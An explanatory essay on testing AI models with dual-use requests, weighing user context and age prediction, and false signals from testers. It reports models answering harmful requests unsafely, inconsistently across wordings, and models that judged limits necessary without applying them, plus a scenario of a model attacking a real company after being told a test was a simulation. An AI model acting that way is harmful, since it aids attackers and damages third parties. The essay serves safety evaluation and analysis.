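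The tasks cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud and misuse of private data, and six kinds of help, such as explaining and planning. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four computer science students then reviewed the results and almost always agreed that the dual-use prompts could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

Uppaal and colleagues gave the prompts to 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer for safety (0 or 1) and helpfulness (from 0 to 1). The researchers multiplied the two grades to get what they call utility, so an unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is. The average utility was 0.42 across all three kinds of request and 0.48 on dual-use requests. GPT-5.4 did best on both, with 0.56 and 0.63. A perfect average isn't realistic, because there is often little a model can safely do for someone with a malicious request.

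An average safety score doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two models are tested on 100 tasks, each with three versions of a request. One model is unsafe on a single version in 30 tasks, and the other is unsafe on all three versions in 10 tasks. Both are safe 90% of the time, but the first is safe on all three versions of only 70 tasks, compared with 90 for the second. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions of a task more often.

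The results for dual-use requests are awkward for a simple version of safe completion:

| What the model did | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a high-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely | 54% | 19% |
| Answered the original request directly | 22% | 52% |

Most of the small remainder were outright refusals. High-level answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones, apparently because an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. In the virus example, if the general explanation allowed 10 million units of extra harm instead of 1 million, refusing would again be the better policy. Changing the task worked much better, but the models chose when to do this and may have done it mostly with requests that had an obvious safe version. The figures therefore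 don't show that the same method would have made the other answers safe.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, some wordings got a safe answer and others didn't. An assistant that behaves like this doesn't apply one policy to everyone who asks the same thing. Part of the variation may be chance, though, because most of the models ran at settings where even an identical prompt can produce different answers.

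Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, this time without its answers, and asked whether each prompt called for full help, limited help or a refusal. Some models mostly chose full help, so they had failed to detect the risk. GPT-5.4 more often judged that limited help was appropriate, although it hadn't limited its help when it answered. Better detection of suspicious requests would do little for a model that can identify the need for limits but doesn't apply them in its answers.

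The grading deserves some caution. On dual-use answers, the automatic grader's harm scores differed from human raters' scores by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers as well as the other models', and GPT-5.4 wrote the test and came first on it. The prompts are synthetic, and each conversation has only one turn.

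A more basic difficulty is that the test varies the intent shown in the prompt, and a real person with a harmful purpose may write the benign version. A model that gives full help to every benign request and none to any malicious one would do very well on the test and still help that person. Irregular would count it as a failure if a model changed its answer only because the user stated a different purpose, while OpenSafeIntent rewards models for adjusting to the purpose a prompt conveys. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a stated harmful purpose counts as strong evidence and a stated good purpose as weak evidence. A model then has reason to refuse the openly malicious version, but its response to the benign version should still depend on what a liar could do with the answer.

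### The case for using context

Irregular acknowledges that its method judges each request without considering the conversation or the user's history, so it can miss a harmful purpose that only becomes visible over several requests. Context can also help honest users. According to Newsroom America, the new Model Spec's section "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend.

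Suppose people ask an assistant to test a company's login page for weak passwords, and 2% of them plan an attack. Suppose also that helping is worthwhile only if that share is below 0.5%. If honest users and attackers are equally likely to write "it's my own company", the claim changes nothing. But suppose 40% of honest users, and only 4% of attackers, have spent months discussing the upkeep of the same website. Among people with that history, the share of attackers falls to 0.2%, so the assistant should help them. (These figures are invented too.)

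Among people without the history, the share who are dishonest rises to about 3%, and the assistant would turn them all away although 97% are honest. The honest ones may be new customers, or people who switched off the assistant's memory for privacy. If the assistant counts a lack of history against users, its use of context disadvantages some people who have done nothing suspicious. It can reduce this harm by offering them a partial answer or another way to show that they control the site.

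An account's history is better evidence about the account than about the present request, because someone else may be using the account or its owner may have a new purpose. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's guidance as saying that models should use context but should not overgeneralise from it, override the details of the request, or give away private information. Months of ordinary questions about a website are therefore a reason to read the next question charitably, but they don't justify help that would be far too dangerous if that reading were wrong.

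### Guessing a user's age

Many services have to judge whether a user's stated age is true, and people have an obvious reason to misstate it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system for ChatGPT that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, and usage patterns over time. When the system isn't confident, ChatGPT defaults to the version for teenagers, which restricts some content. An adult placed there by mistake can regain full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie that an outside company checks.

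A user's claim to be a minor is stronger evidence than a claim to be an adult. An adult and a 15-year-old who wants fewer restrictions may both enter an adult date of birth, but few adults have a reason to claim to be 15. The system only has to select a version of the service, so it doesn't need to determine whether a wrong date was a lie or a mistake.

OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, and the default makes them important. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90 of them but also places 5% of the 900 adults in the teenage version. Those 45 adults would make up a third of the users in that version. If a more cautious setting placed 97 of the teenagers and 20% of the adults there, adults would make up 65%. The more cautious setting may still be the right choice if exposing a teenager to unsuitable material is much worse than inconveniencing an adult. Some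 adults won't want to send a selfie to appeal, so the number of appeals would understate the number of adults misclassified.

### A false signal sent by mistake

An assistant can also receive false information from people it has good reason to trust. For example, engineers testing how well a model can break into computer systems might tell it that everything it can reach is a simulation, without realizing that they have connected the test to the internet. If the model relies on this, it may attack a real company.

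Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the model, so the false statement is noise. It is also more dangerous than most lies from users, because it has the authority of the people running the test and seems to remove any reason to be careful.

The model should not rely on the engineers' sincerity here. Suppose it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and that the loss is 1 if it takes care unnecessarily and 1,000 if it attacks a real system. The expected loss is then about 1 for taking care and 10 for attacking, so the model should act as if the systems were real even though they almost certainly aren't.

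Mowshowitz quotes a similar rule from OpenAI's new Model Spec, under which models should treat the side effects of their actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. He objects that the rule should cover all the effects of an action, and the example supports him, because breaking into a system is part of the task, not a side effect. The exception is also a weakness, because someone who mistakenly believes that a test is sealed off from the internet could give the explicit instruction that the rule allows.
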